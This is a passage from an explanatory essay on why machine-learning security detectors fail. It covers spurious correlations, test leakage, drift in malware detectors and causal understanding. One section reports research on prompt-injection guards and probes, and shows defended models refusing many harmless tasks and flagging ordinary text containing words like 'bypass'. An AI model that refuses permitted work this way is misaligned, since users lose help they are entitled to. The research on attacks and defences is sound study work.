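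The reviewers marked reliance on spurious correlations as clearly present in 20% of the 30 papers. The true share may well be higher, because the reviewers could not judge this pitfall when a paper did not try to explain its detector's decisions, and they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. The papers were also not a random sample, so the percentage is only a rough guide to the field.

Arp and colleagues also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their view, and 49 replied, representing 13 of the papers. All 49 agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and they named 2.77 on average. They agreed with the reviewers' specific findings 63% of the time on average.

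Security researchers have since begun using large language models to find vulnerabilities, repair code and detect abuse. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar review of this research. They examined all 72 papers they could find that relied on language models and appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, some old and some specific to language models, and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed about 16% of these problems. The earlier review found at least three of ten pitfalls in every paper, but the two reviews used different lists, so the lower minimum isn't evidence of improvement.

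Spurious correlations affected, or probably affected, 22 of the 72 papers. For 17 of these, the reviewers judged the problem likely without direct evidence. Evertz and colleagues also found that about half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets are longer than 512 tokens, the limit for several of the detectors. These detectors can cut off the faulty line before analysis begins, much as VulDeePecker did with its 50-token limit. They mention earlier work in which language models scored highly on vulnerability tests even after researchers had removed the structure of the code.

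### Leaked test answers

Data leakage, where test cases also appear in the training data, affected or probably affected 47 of the 72 papers. Leakage inflates the test score, as a wrong cue such as buffer size does, but it does so because the detector can answer from memory. It is hard to rule out for language models, because their makers train them on huge amounts of internet text and often don't disclose which text. For 27 of the 47 papers, the reviewers inferred leakage from circumstantial evidence, such as test data that were online before the model's training ended.

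Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by causing it on purpose. They trained CodeT5+, a language model for code, on 60% of each of three vulnerability datasets, keeping 20% for testing. Then they trained it again with a fifth of the test cases added to the training data, then two fifths, and so on up to all of them. The F1 score rose almost linearly with the share of test cases leaked. Leaking a fifth of them added between 0.08 and 0.11.

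Simple arithmetic gives a gain of about this size. If a detector correctly classifies 55% of new cases and 100% of the cases it has memorised, memorising a fifth of the test raises its accuracy by 9 points, to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 100% = 64%. It would still correctly classify only 55% of a customer's code. The weaker a detector is on new cases, the more it gains from leakage, so leakage can also make a poor detector look nearly as good as a better one.

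The experiment shows what leakage would do, but not whether it has happened to commercial models. Evertz and colleagues checked seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions from one of the datasets, and of 100 notes that programmers had attached to their changes, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the functions or notes, even approximately. A model can benefit from text that it can't recite, so the test doesn't rule out leakage. Still, the researchers had expected to find some, because the dataset comes from well-known public projects.

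### Classifiers that guard AI systems

Developers now also use learned detectors to protect language models. One threat is prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Some developers put a separate classifier, or guard, in front of the model to check incoming text. Others train the model to ignore or refuse injected instructions. Both approaches use training examples of attacks and harmless text.

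Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested how these defences affect responses to text that contains no attack. In one test they put two unrelated exam questions in the same prompt. The language model Llama 3, without any defence, refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. With another defence, SecAlign, it refused 3.5% and 34%. A second model, Mistral, refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second after SecAlign training.

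This is probably because injected instructions in the training examples usually came late in the prompt, so a late position predicted an attack. But whether an instruction is an injection depends on who wrote it, and position is only a rough guide to that. If a user asks two questions in one message, the model should answer both. A new, unrelated task that follows the first does look like an injection, though, and in some applications the model should ignore it.

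Guards can also react to single words. Li and colleagues tested five guards on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, and then on the same prompts with those words removed. They also measured how often the guards rejected prompts from a much larger set of ordinary harmless ones.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts rejected | Prompts with trigger words rejected | Same prompts rejected, words removed |
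|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns of figures make a fairer comparison than the first two, which Li and colleagues emphasise. The gap between the first two reaches 49 points for LakeraGuard, but those columns come from different prompts, which may differ in more than the trigger words. Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAIv2's false alarms by 30 points, so the words clearly mattered a great deal. It cut LakeraGuard's by only about 11 points, so something else about the prompts must have caused most of its rejections. FMOPS and Deepset rejected about two thirds of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words account for only a small part of their false alarms.

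This kind of failure is worse in an agent, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps using tools such as e-mail or a calendar. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave models 97 harmless tasks of this kind. Versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 46–47% of them at the first step, before reading any outside material that could have contained an attack. The same versions refused 25% and 36% of 61 passages of ordinary technical documentation that used words like "bypass" and "override". Versions trained with StruQ refused 71% and 55% of these passages.

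The defended model Meta SecAlign, a later version built on Llama 3.1, did much better, refusing none of the 97 tasks at the first step. Both the underlying model and the training were new, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. Still, the result shows that training against prompt injection doesn't have to produce so many false refusals.

### Probes

A probe, another kind of guard, is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to estimate whether a request is harmful. Activations are the numbers the model computes to represent text internally as it processes a request. Probes add little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. They also seem promising because, if the activations represent the meaning of a request, a probe might detect harmfulness itself and not just suspicious words.

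Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes for detecting harmful requests on models from three families. The probes were right more than 98% of the time when the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests. When probes trained on one collection of harmful requests were tested on two others, HarmBench and AdvBench, they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, depending on the model and the training set. Using larger models did not improve the results.

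Some of these results are worse than guessing. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 flagged 5.4% of harmless requests from a new dataset, but only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe that had learned nothing would flag both at about the same rate. This one must have learned a cue that was more common in the harmless requests than in the harmful ones, perhaps the way each dataset's compilers phrased their requests.

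Three further tests support that reading. First, Wang and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier, from the same family as early spam filters, on the same data. Its accuracy on requests from familiar datasets was usually above 95%. A detector can therefore score high on such requests using vocabulary alone, though this doesn't prove that the probes did so.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had correctly classified 99.5% of the original AdvBench requests, but it flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, changing their form but not their meaning, the same probe flagged only 4%. Since the requests were harmless both times, the probe was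 responding to their form.

The third test used harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The probes flagged 40–80% of them.

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so a probe could infer the label from the source, as the COVID-19 X-ray detectors did. Training on more varied data appears to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets and three models, and tested probes on each dataset after training them on the others. They measured how often a probe gives a malicious request a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. On HarmBench, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 81%, which is well short of perfect but far from the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw. However, David and Fomin used a different measure, which depends only on the order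 of the scores. A probe can do well on it even if its alarm threshold is badly placed for a new dataset.

David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, also improved the probes by following the user's request with a short instruction to classify it and reading the activations at that point. This raised the score by up to about 4 percentage points on average, and raised the 81% on HarmBench to 91%. Asking the model to sort requests into "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". This is one reason they do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness as such.

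Earlier work by Fomin complicates the explanation that detectors do badly on new data because they rely on shortcuts. Detectors of malicious requests scored 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training than on familiar ones. Fomin looked for features that identified the source dataset, tested whether the detectors' reliance on them caused the gap, and found that it did not. Wrong cues are well documented in probes, but a probe can also do badly on a new dataset because the attacks there are unlike any in its training data.

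## Why do detectors miss new attacks and get worse with time?

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) is a well-known criticism of their own field, network intrusion detection. It is based on the difficulty of recognising attacks unlike any in the training data. They had noticed that researchers published a great deal on learned detectors, while the people who run networks hardly used them and mostly kept to signatures.

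Many of those detectors, such as KITSUNE, learn only what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, in the hope of catching attacks that nobody has seen before. Sommer and Paxson objected that learning is much better at recognising things that resemble earlier examples than at finding new ones. Unlike a spam filter, which learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, a detector trained only on normal traffic has to treat everything unfamiliar as an attack. That works only if the examples cover everything normal. Textbooks call this the closed-world assumption, and it rarely holds on a real network, where people often install new programs or move unusually large files.

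Normal traffic also varies more than outsiders expect. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change a great deal within hours or even seconds, so unusual but harmless traffic is common. A detector can flag traffic as unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this difference the semantic gap. Closing it takes knowledge that isn't in the traffic, such as whether a site allows file-sharing software. Mistakes also do more harm than they would in an online shop's book recommendations, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

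Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful for intrusion detection, but that it was better suited to finding variations of known attacks than new ones, because developers can train on examples of both the attacks and normal traffic. They also advised researchers to aim at a narrow, clearly described threat, and to find out both how high a detector scores and why it works.

Most of the malware detectors described so far train on both classes, so they avoid the hardest version of the problem. But they must still score programs that resemble neither class.

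### A high score without evidence

Suppose a malware detector uses one feature, *x*, the number of network connections a program opens per second. After training, it computes the score

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x-1)}}$$

In every program in the training data, *x* was between 0 and 1. Over that range the score runs from 0.27 to 0.73, so the detector never gives a confident score to programs like those it trained on. But a program with *x* = 10 scores above 0.9999.

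The formula's score depends on how far *x* is from 0.5, where the two labels are equally likely, and not on how many training programs had a similar *x*. A different formula could follow the same curve up to *x* = 1 and then fall towards zero, giving the new program a harmless label. The score of 0.9999 therefore comes from the developers' choice of formula and isn't evidence about the program. Programs with *x* far above 1 are a blind spot, a kind of case the training data did not cover.

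Detectors built from decision trees give less extreme scores for values larger than any in the training data, because a tree keeps giving the score it gave at the largest training value. The training data support that score no better than a more extreme one.

A detector can also miss a new attack because its feature doesn't measure what is new about the attack. For example, a new kind of spyware might collect files quietly and send them out once a day, so that *x* is close to 0.1. The detector would give it a score of 0.31 and let it through. A detector that gave no verdict on unfamiliar inputs would give none at *x* = 10, but it would still classify this spyware, because many harmless training programs had the same *x*.

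### Three kinds of shift

Blind spots matter more when the cases a detector is used on move away from its training distribution. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes three kinds of shift: a change in the inputs *x*, in the labels *y*, or in the relation between them.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes. For example, when an Android update adds new functions and developers start to use them, apps look different from those in the training data, even if any particular app is as likely to be malicious as before.

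Label shift is a change in *p*(*y*), the share of cases with each label. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps gives an app a 90% chance of being malware, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one app in ten is malicious where the detector is used, the odds before looking at the app are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds are then 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

In concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same features come to indicate a different label. Suppose that when the developers collected their data, only tools for blind users requested permission to read the screen, and that criminals later wrote apps that requested it to steal passwords. An app with this permission was almost certainly harmless then but may well be malware now.

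These kinds of shift overlap. In the label-shift example, the correct probability for an app with the same features fell from 90% to 50%, so *p*(*y* | *x*) changed too. Alam and colleagues note that the effects are hard to separate in a limited sample, so security researchers tend to call all of them concept drift. Here the term means any distribution shift that builds up over time. The distinction is still useful in practice. Developers can correct the scores with arithmetic, as above, if only the share of malware has changed, but they need newly labelled apps to find out whether criminals have adopted a permission that used to be harmless.

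### Testing in order of time

The usual test hides drift because it ignores dates. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They tested DREBIN and another published detector, MaMaDroid, which examines the calls between an app's functions.

They first used the standard method, which splits the apps at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been tested. DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data. A detector may then train on apps from 2016 and be tested on a relative from 2014. Real users can only train on apps that already exist, so the researchers next trained on apps from 2014 and tested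 on those from 2015 and 2016. DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

Drift may not explain the whole fall, because detectors in the random split also had more training data (nine tenths of three years' apps, rather than a single year's). But predicting forwards does seem harder than predicting backwards, since detectors trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones scored 0.76 and 0.49.

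The time-ordered test also changed the detectors' ranking. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original papers, but a neural network using DREBIN's features did best over two years, with an average score of 0.64. DREBIN itself beat that network for the first few months.

MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 also came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained a version on older apps, 90% of them malware, and tested it on newer ones. It scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. The detector caught the same share of malware both times, but its false alarms lowered the score far more when most of the apps were harmless. According to estimates they collected, between 6% and 19% of apps on phones are malicious.

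### Recent measurements of decay

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed detectors for longer. They gathered more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on the apps from 2013 and 2014, and never updated the detectors. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a common method of building decision trees.

| Test apps from | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
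|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 (held out) | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector came to miss most malware while its false-positive rate halved. Anyone judging it by its false alarms would have thought it was improving, because missed malware raises no alarm to check. DREBIN got worse in much the same way in Pendlebury and colleagues' test, with 3,851 misses and 965 false alarms over two years. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps change less than malware does.

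The F1 score dropped sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. The researchers interpreted the drops as strong drift. But they had trouble finding enough malware from 2017 and 2024, and the F1 score falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector is no worse. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on how rare malware is, so it is better evidence here.

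Other detectors have aged more slowly. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees on Windows files from September 2019 and earlier, and the F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which an Android detector declined much faster, from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. The rate of decline evidently depends on the platform, the features and the years, so a buyer can't infer it from someone else's detector.

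Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, checked whether features associated with malware or with harmless software in the training data kept that association in the next batch of files. Across months and retraining methods, detectors scored lower when fewer features had kept their association, with a correlation of 0.72 on Windows files and 0.58 on Android apps. This is fairly direct evidence that detectors get worse because the correlations they learned stop holding, though some detectors scored differently even when their features were equally stable.

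### Retraining and the price of labels

Retraining the detector on newer cases helps a great deal. Minnei and colleagues trained a detector on one month of Windows files and tested it on the following months of 2017 and 2018, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%. Without retraining, it caught 56.6% of malware on average. Retrained every month with a correct label for every new file, it caught 86.7%. The gap may be somewhat inflated because their data combined two collections made in different ways, which added an artificial change at the new year.

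Labelling every file takes a lot of work, because an expert may have to take a suspicious program apart to see what it does. Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much a smaller number of labels would help. Each month they labelled only the apps whose scores were closest to the threshold, a method called uncertainty sampling, and retrained the detectors. The working days in the table are based on an estimate they cite, that an average company can label 80 programs a day by hand.

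| New apps labelled | Labels over two years | Working days | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Nine days of labelling gave DREBIN more than half of the improvement it could get from retraining, and labelling everything was hardly better than labelling a tenth. But even full retraining didn't bring either detector back to its score on the random split. A later version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. And 80 labels a day is tiny compared with the 4.5 million new malware files that Microsoft reported blocking every day in 2025 (quoted by Saul and colleagues).

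Uncertainty sampling overlooks programs that the detector scores confidently without evidence. The one-feature detector gives the program with *x* = 10 a score of more than 0.9999 despite having no evidence about such programs, so uncertainty sampling would never choose it for labelling. This may be why the method did badly when labels were very scarce in Minnei and colleagues' Windows test. With 1% of files labelled, a detector trained using a version of uncertainty sampling caught 59.4% of malware, compared with 67.0% when files were chosen at random. The best method, which looks for files that are both uncertain and different from one another, reached 69.0%. With 10% labelled, uncertainty sampling reached 85.5% and random choice 79.0%.

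Developers can avoid paying for labels by letting the detector label new files itself and retraining it on the labels it is most confident about. Minnei and colleagues found that this was worse than not retraining at all, because the detector was training on its own mistakes. The share of malware it caught fell from 56.6% without retraining to 52.1% when they used a tenth of the new files, and to 48.1% when they used four fifths. But Alam and colleagues report that a more elaborate version, with separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless software that adapt over time, improved detectors on five datasets. Minnei and colleagues also tried separate thresholds, without success, so the benefit probably depends on the details of the method.

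Labels also arrive late. Alam and colleagues write that automated systems that run suspicious files have long queues, and that human analysts are even scarcer. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts can take about a year to stabilize. But their retraining experiment, like Minnei and colleagues', supplied each month's correct labels as soon as the month ended, so a company that has to wait for labels should expect less improvement from retraining.

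Retraining a detector on new malware can also make it worse at recognising old malware, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *SEED* (2026) describes this as a practical concern because malware families often reappear. Keeping the old examples in the training set helps, but the set then grows with every update.

### Noticing drift

A company could save effort by retraining a detector only once it has started to fail. The most common way to detect this is to monitor the error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) points out that this requires correct labels immediately. In malware detection, the labels may arrive long after the damage has been done.

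The alternative is to monitor the inputs and retrain when they change. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used a program that learns the region where most files lie and measures the proportion of new files that fall outside it. They retrained the classifier when that proportion changed enough. Across 20 combinations of malware families, this was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining at fixed intervals, and it required fewer retrainings. Kalný and colleagues cite a similar result from 2025, in which about 40% fewer retrainings reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

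Watching inputs can't reveal every kind of shift. If criminals start to use a permission that harmless apps request just as often as before, the inputs may look almost the same even though the permission has become a stronger sign of malware. Kalný and colleagues instead trained decision trees on successive periods and tested whether the amount the trees' rules changed predicted a loss of accuracy. It did so consistently in only one of their set-ups, which used two-month periods, and no method was best for every pair of malware families.

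### Opponents who react

Software changes for ordinary reasons, such as new programming tools and new versions of Android. A waterbird detector faces similar change when photographers buy new cameras, but a malware detector also faces developers who deliberately change their code to evade it. Saul and colleagues mention earlier research that found malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services, read the verdicts, and revise the code until no product flags it.

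Deliberate evasion makes a test score less informative, because the score is an average over a fixed set of cases. Suppose a detector catches 99 of 100 variants of a malicious program. An attacker who can test the variants in advance will send every victim the one it misses, and the detector will catch none of the actual attacks. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as a worst case of concept drift. In 2019, researchers showed that they could get known malware past Cylance's commercial antivirus product, which used a learned detector.

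Sommer and Paxson thought in 2010 that this danger was small for many networks, because studying a particular detector takes time and skill, and most attackers were looking for any easy target. That argument is weaker for a product that many companies use, because an attacker has to find a blind spot only once. It is weaker still when attackers can use a public service to test a file against dozens of products.

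Some features are harder for an attacker to change than others. Malware authors can compress or encrypt a program to change its bytes without changing what it does, but a program that steals files has to read them. Saul and colleagues therefore used the language model Gemini 3 to write detection rules from records of what malicious files did when run. They combined these rules with a conventional detector and the model's verdicts on the records. After a year without retraining, the combined system's F1 score was still 0.975, while the conventional detector's had fallen to 0.91. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the files date from 2019 and 2020 and Gemini 3 was trained years later, perhaps on descriptions of malware that was meant to be new to it.

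## Does training on correlations mean that a model lacks understanding?

A detector that relies on which store an app came from, or misses malware because attackers have rewritten it, can seem never to have understood what it was detecting. People who make the argument from correlation reach the same conclusion from the way detectors are trained. Critics and defenders of this inference both have good arguments, and they don't always mean the same thing by "understand".

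### What correlations leave out

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what goes with what, such as how many of the apps that contain a certain advertising library are malicious. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody changed something, such as whether deleting the library would make the apps safe. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether an app with the library that stole someone's contacts would have done so without it. Pearl argues that answers on one level don't generally settle questions on the next.

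Suppose that 500 of 1,000 apps contain the library, and that 400 of those are malicious. Of the 500 without it, 100 are malicious. Two explanations fit these counts equally well. Criminals may favour the library because it pays well, or the library may itself carry the malicious code into apps. If the app store deleted the library everywhere, 500 apps would still be malicious under the first explanation, because the criminals' own code would remain. Under the second, only 200 would be. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a change that somebody makes,

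$$P(\text{malicious}\mid \text{no library})=0.2,\qquad P(\text{malicious}\mid do(\text{no library}))=0.5\ \text{or}\ 0.2$$

A detector that scores apps as they are does equally well in both cases, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help anyone tell the cases apart. Richens and Everitt (2024) likewise point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that even with enough data to learn how often every combination of features and labels occurs, one can't in general tell which causes which. An experiment could settle the question, and so could outside knowledge, such as what the library's code does.

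The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their terms, form is something like the letters on a page, and meaning connects the form to something outside language. One of their examples was a system trained on Java programs without any record of what the programs do when they run. It might learn to write convincing Java, but they saw no reason to expect it to work out a program's output.

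### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, asked what must be true of an agent that keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. They proved that if the agent chooses optimally under a large enough set of changes, an observer can reconstruct the causal structure of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. In this sense the agent must have learned a causal model. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

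The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether an app is malicious and scores a point when it is right. The observer tells the agent that, with probability *q*, somebody will swap the app for a malicious one. If a share *p* of ordinary apps is malicious, the chance that the agent faces a malicious app is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and its best guess switches from "harmless" to "malicious" when that chance passes one half. An agent that switches at *q* = 3/8 must be treating *p* as 0.2. The observer can also work out which parts of the environment affect which by announcing changes to other parts.

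So training on correlations doesn't show that an agent lacks a causal model. If the training produced an agent this robust, the agent would have such a model. But the theorem also partly supports the critics, because it implies that a detector without a causal model must do badly under some change. And as Richens and Everitt point out, a detector can adapt to changes in its inputs or in the mix of labels only if its training data are enough to identify the causal relations between them. The data in the advertising library aren't enough to identify those relations.

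The theorem requires far more of an agent than any test requires of a real detector. It covers all mixtures of a broad class of changes to the environment, and in the idealised case the agent knows which change has happened. It also leaves out some changes that matter in security. Richens and Everitt mention that their framework doesn't naturally cover selection bias, which misled the app detector that relied on the store.

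The argument from correlation is also weak because it depends on training data recording only passive observations. This is roughly true of a table of apps and labels, but a language model trains on text in which people report experiments, explain why a fix worked, and describe what happened when they deleted a library. Programmers also publish tests that specify what output a program should give, so real code is rarely as bare as the code in Bender and Koller's example. The model still learns correlations between words, but some of those words describe interventions and their results. An agent that can use a computer can also change something itself and see what happens.

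A model may still fail to learn the right causal relations from such text, since people also write false explanations, and a model can repeat a true one without applying it to a new case. But because of such text, Pearl's levels rule out less for a language model than for a detector trained on a table of apps.

### Othello moves and planetary orbits

Some researchers have looked for internal models directly. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained only the names of squares in the order of play, without boards or rules. The researchers then trained probes that could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit that board. The editing experiment is more important because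 it shows that the network used the information rather than merely containing it.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a case that suggests the opposite in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network of the type used in language models on the positions of simulated planets orbiting suns. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The astronomer Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits, using geometric patterns, but Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law as well as how to predict orbits.

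The researchers therefore trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newton's laws should need only a few examples to get the remaining forces right, but this one got them badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity that was different for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions.

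For Othello and a simpler puzzle, Vafa and colleagues measured what a model takes from a small amount of new data. They labelled each state of the board 0 or 1 at random, trained the model further on a few examples, and looked at its predictions for other sequences of moves. They calculated two quantities:

$$R=P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),\qquad D=P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

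Here *x* and *x*′ are sequences of moves, φ gives the board that each leads to, and *m̂* is the model's prediction after the extra training. *R* is high if the model makes similar predictions for sequences that lead to the same board, and *D* is high if it makes different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards. Both measures are necessary because a model that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect *R* but a *D* of zero.

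The tested models relied mostly on which moves were legal next, and much less on the board itself. This fits their training, because the correct prediction is the same for any two boards that allow the same moves.

This doesn't contradict the Othello editing experiment, because a network can use its representation of the board to choose moves without relying on it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues also criticise ordinary probes, since a probe may be able to read several descriptions of the same situation from the activations, and its success doesn't show which of them the model uses. Their own test is limited to what a model does after a particular kind of extra training, and a model that fails may still contain the relevant information in a form that this training didn't use. The orbit network was also a specialised one that hadn't been trained on physics books.

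### What "understanding" could mean

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. For Bender and Koller, understanding language requires a connection between words and the world. Their argument rests on what the training data contain, so a high test score wouldn't refute it, but it applies less clearly to a system trained on the results of running programs. Richens and Everitt are concerned with causal models, which researchers can test for by changing an agent's environment and observing how it behaves, though only with the changes they think of trying. Some people also use "understanding" to mean a conscious grasp of what something is about. A buyer doesn't need to know whether a detector has that, and no test of its verdicts could show it.

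For someone using a detector, the most useful sense of "understanding" is close to *R* and *D*. The detector's verdict should stay the same when only irrelevant features change, and change when the thing to be detected appears or disappears. A detector can meet this standard in some cases and not others, so understanding in this sense comes in degrees.

### A vulnerability and its patch

Software vulnerabilities are a good test case because changing one line can make dangerous code safe. Suppose a function copies a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. An attacker can send a longer name and overwrite nearby memory. The patch adds one line, which returns an error if the name is longer than 64 bytes. A paired test uses both versions, and a detector passes only if it flags the original and clears the patched one. The two versions are nearly identical and have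 the same purpose, so a detector can't pass by recognising the kind of code that tends to be vulnerable.

Researchers can also rewrite the function without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming its variables or adding a comment, and the model's verdict should stay the same. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, renamed the variables, methods and classes in a public collection of more than 2,000 Java test cases. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.69, and GPT-5's fell from 0.87 to 0.84. The score of o3-mini, which like GPT-5 works through a problem before answering, stayed at 0.86. So at least some general models depend little on names, but renaming doesn't test whether their verdicts would change if the vulnerability were patched.

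In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test. They combined three public collections of C and C++ code and built two datasets with the same vulnerable functions. The harmless functions were patched versions of the vulnerable ones in the first dataset and unrelated functions in the second. On each dataset, they fine-tuned five language models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, once to give only a verdict and once to explain their reasoning first. The explanations used for training were written by a stronger language model that had been given the correct label. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1.

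| Harmless code in training | Explains first | Harmless code in test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | Unrelated | 85.0% | 23.7% |
| Unrelated | No | Patched | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Unrelated | Yes | Patched | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Patched | No | Patched | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Patched | Yes | Patched | 59.8% | 54.0% |

The model trained on unrelated code flags almost every patched function, although it looks useful in the usual kind of test. All five models flagged patched functions this way when they gave only a verdict, with F1 scores of 72.4% to 72.9% on the patched pairs. About 57% of the functions in the patched-pair test were vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 73%.

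Training the models to explain themselves reduced false alarms on patched code, which Huang and colleagues count as improved robustness. But the explaining version of Llama also caught far fewer vulnerable functions. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate grew only from 2.6 to 4.8 points, so most of the change came from flagging less code of either kind. Training on patched pairs worked better, giving Llama a gap of 10 points. Llama was still a weak detector, but the result is evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model something about the difference a patch makes.

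Memorization may be a simpler explanation for part of the 94.4%. The vulnerable functions in both tests come from the same pool, yet the model flagged 85.0% of them in one test and 97.0% in the other. If the researchers split the two datasets separately, the paired test could include vulnerable functions from the model's training data. A model that had memorized one of those functions would probably flag its nearly identical patched version too.

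Huang and colleagues also applied seven rewrites that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, including new names, extra spaces and code that can never run. The F1 scores of models that gave only a verdict fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points, while those of models that also gave an explanation mostly changed by about a point or less. The verdict-only models also did slightly worse when a patch changed less of the code, but the correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value. The researchers acknowledge that small patches are harder for anyone to spot, including human experts.

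The researchers argue that increasing model size alone is unlikely to fix the problem, but they did not test any larger models. The data also limit how well any model could have scored. The labels come from developers' records of security fixes, and the researchers cite evidence only that more than half of the labels in each source collection are correct.

### Why one answer for both versions can earn a good score

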